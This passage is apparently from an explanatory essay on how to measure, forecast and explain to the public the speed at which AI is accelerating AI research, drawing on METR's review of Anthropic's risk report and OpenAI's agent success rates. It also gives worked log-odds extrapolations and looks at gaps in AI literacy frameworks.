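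The main public evidence is an index that combines models' scores on many tests. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the tests give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3.

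The finding covers only well-specified tasks. AP (2026) omitted this limit from the summary line of its report, where it wrote that Anthropic was developing its AI systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". A reader could easily assume that the speed-up extends to judging which research is worth doing, where the evidence for it is much weaker.

Rounding can mislead as well. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR read the private version of the same document and calculated that one of its indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Both statements are true, but "about 2, with wide uncertainty" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that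 the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The cause of the speed-up is less certain than its size. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. The assessment wasn't a controlled experiment. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR found most informative from the published version, saying it could help competitors, so readers have to take much of the argument on trust.

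Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, separately from the power that trains the final model. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that allowing for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. He uses a formula from another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt:

rate of progress in methods ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

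Labour here includes work by AI. Doubling labour alone raises the rate of progress by about 46%, doubling research compute alone raises it by about 37%, and doubling both doubles it. If Anthropic greatly increased its research compute as its AI improved, some of the acceleration came from the extra compute.

The disagreement is partly about how to assign credit. Tadepalli argues that AI gave Anthropic a reason to buy the chips, because faster researchers have more ideas to test. Someone could therefore credit AI with the whole acceleration. Distinguishing AI's contribution from that of the chips still matters for forecasts, because on Tadepalli's account a chip shortage would slow progress even if AI kept getting better at research.

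### From a speed-up to a date

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a twofold speed-up is more dramatic than it sounds. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, better methods have to account for all of the acceleration. To double the overall rate, methods would have to improve three times as fast as before if they and compute used to contribute equally, or two and a half times as fast if methods used to contribute two thirds.

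Improving methods faster requires a larger increase in labour than in speed, because researchers still need computing power for their experiments. If labour and research compute matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up in methods. Cotra puts that speed-up at two to three times, which requires four to nine times as much labour. She raises the estimate to about ten times because researchers have already found many of the easier improvements.

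She notes that this roughly matches the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report, but that is weak support. When Anthropic cited a staff survey in an earlier risk report, METR (2026) said the results provided little evidence about risk because of the survey's small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks the company to publish the question and how long people spent answering it.

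Cotra writes that a "naive extrapolation" reaches superintelligence within a year if better AI keeps speeding up the research that produces better AI. This assumes that the tests reflect the abilities research needs and that AI caused most of the speed-up. It also assumes that each new model speeds up research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements, and that there is enough computing power to test the extra ideas. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the projected date moves later, perhaps by many years.

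Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, finds the short timeline more convincing, partly because METR saw no clear bottleneck ahead. He adds that someone looking only at public models could reasonably have seen a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos and no lasting acceleration, though the unreleased models make that harder to believe. He notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. He also acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit bottlenecks.

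Kapoor and colleagues also expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. Two of them argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, that even electricity and the internet were "normal" in this sense. Their example is medicine, where AI may speed up the search for new drugs but clinical trials take years. They don't regard that delay as fixed, and want researchers to ask how to make trials faster.

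A person can accept both METR's estimate and this argument, because the estimate is about how fast models improve, while the argument is about how fast the world changes. The two sides disagree about whether superintelligence would bypass obstacles such as clinical trials. No measurement from 2026 can settle that, so a public account should present it as an open question.

The obstacles are also smaller inside the companies that build AI. In January 2026 the median OpenAI researcher made only modest use of coding agents. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day, and by October $2,400. These researchers build the tools and don't pay for them, so hospitals and schools will probably take much longer to adopt them. Someone could reasonably expect research at AI companies to change within a year or two and most workplaces over decades.

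Words such as "acceleration" also need definitions. In its 2025 pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, METR defined a threefold acceleration as a two-year period in which effective compute grows by at least the same factor as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Even with this definition, METR found signs that some forecasters had understood the idea differently.

### One trend, several dates

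OpenAI's figures for tasks of two to four hours show how a forecast depends on its assumptions. The success rate rose from 23% to 46% in seven months, or about 3.3 percentage points a month. At that rate, it would reach 90% about 13 months after October 2026 and pass 100% about three months later. A success rate can't exceed 100%, so the increase can't stay linear for long.

Log-odds, which METR also uses to fit its curve, avoid this problem because they can keep rising without the success rate ever reaching 100%. They rose from −1.21 to −0.16, or about 0.15 a month. A rate of 90% corresponds to 2.20 and a rate of 99% to 4.60, so the time from October is:

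to 90%: (2.20 + 0.16)/0.15 ≈ 16 months

to 99%: (4.60 + 0.16)/0.15 ≈ 32 months

The table also includes a case where half of the past rise in log-odds came from researchers choosing more suitable tasks, and those choices then stop improving.

| Assumption | 90% success | 99% success |
|---|---|---|
| Same rise in percentage points each month | 13 months (late 2027) | 16 months (early 2028) |
| Same rise in log-odds each month | 16 months (early 2028) | 32 months (mid-2029) |
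| Half that rise in log-odds each month | 31 months (mid-2029) | 64 months (early 2032) |

All of these dates come from a line through two measurements, which would fit perfectly whatever the real trend was. Success on tasks of four to eight hours started lower than on shorter tasks but rose faster in log-odds. If both trends continued, agents would do better on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones by the end of 2027. That could happen if researchers choose the longer tasks more carefully, but it is more likely that at least one trend will change.

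None of the dates covers projects that take a person weeks. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which is close to the 90% date in the middle row, but that row is about finishing most two-to-four-hour tasks, a much easier goal. In the company's September report, high-level planning was still a tiny part of agents' output.

A forecast is more useful when it includes an early test. If the trend holds, the success rate in April 2027 should be between 66% and 68%. If it is still about 50%, the pace of improvement since October would put 90% nearly seven years further away. Readers can check this only if OpenAI publishes a comparable figure. The company has renewed its proposal that AI companies report such measures, but it gave no date for its own next update.

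A short public version might read:

> AI companies now hand some of their own research to AI agents, which work through a task in many steps. Developers train these agents partly by rewarding attempts that succeed. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents finished 46% of the tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Part of the rise may have come from staff getting better at choosing tasks that suit the agents. If the rise continues at the same rate, agents will finish 90% of such tasks by early 2028 and 99% by mid-2029. Reaching those levels on longer projects could take much more time. If the figure is still near 50% in spring 2027, these dates are probably far too early.

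The paragraph makes clear whose estimate it is and describes task length in human working time, which helps prevent the most common misreading of METR's graph. The sentence about staff choosing better tasks keeps readers from attributing the whole rise to better agents. Nobody has tested the paragraph on readers, and some may still remember only "90% by 2028".

### What AI literacy frameworks leave out

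Published frameworks for AI literacy cover the early parts of such an account much better than the later ones. The European Commission and the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, published a draft framework for schools in May 2025. Its 22 competences include deciding whether to accept, revise or reject an AI's output, and explaining how systems work without using humanlike terms. Another is evaluating systems against set criteria, which is close to interpreting a success rate. None involves judging a claim about how fast AI will improve.

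The US Department of Labor's February 2026 framework for workers covers the principles of AI, its uses, and how to direct it, evaluate its output and use it responsibly. It also advises trainers to update their courses as AI changes. This allows for progress in AI, but leaves trainers to keep track of it themselves.

An older list of 17 competencies, which Duri Long and Brian Magerko published in 2020, includes imagining possible future uses of AI and their effects. This exercise is worthwhile, but a student could do it well without learning to tell a careful forecast from a careless one.

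The frameworks leave out particular forecasts with good reason, since a course that taught students to expect AGI in a certain year could be wrong before they left school. Knowing how to read a forecast would stay useful for longer. Students already learn what a 70% chance of rain means without memorising next week's weather. A teacher could give them two measurements of AI's success rate and ask them to extend the trend in two ways. When the next figure came out, they could check their predictions and learn how confident they should have been.

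### What to keep when space is short

A full account with all seven parts would take several pages, which is more than most people will read about AI training. Even the public paragraph above is longer than many news items. A writer with less room has to rank the parts according to what readers need to decide.

For readers who want to know how fast AI is progressing, the writer should start with the measurement, including the task length, success rate, date and source. The writer should then explain what the measurement doesn't cover, because readers most often go wrong there. If the writer gives a forecast, its main assumption and an early test should come next. After that, the writer should cover what drives the pace of progress, then the training that follows pretraining, and tools. Pretraining can come last because it is least likely to improve a reader's forecast, since experts who understand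 it well still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive.

An account for someone deciding whether to trust a chatbot's medical answer should start with the chatbot's known failures, then cover whether it searched for its answer and why a false answer can look just like a true one. It can leave out the forecast of AI progress.

This ranking is based on argument, and an experiment could overturn it. Researchers could give people versions of the account with different parts missing, then score their forecasts of events in the following year. If leaving out pretraining made the forecasts worse, pretraining should rank higher.

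A writer with room for only one sentence could say that OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents finished about 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. A reader who remembers this figure can compare it with the next one, even though the sentence contains no forecast.
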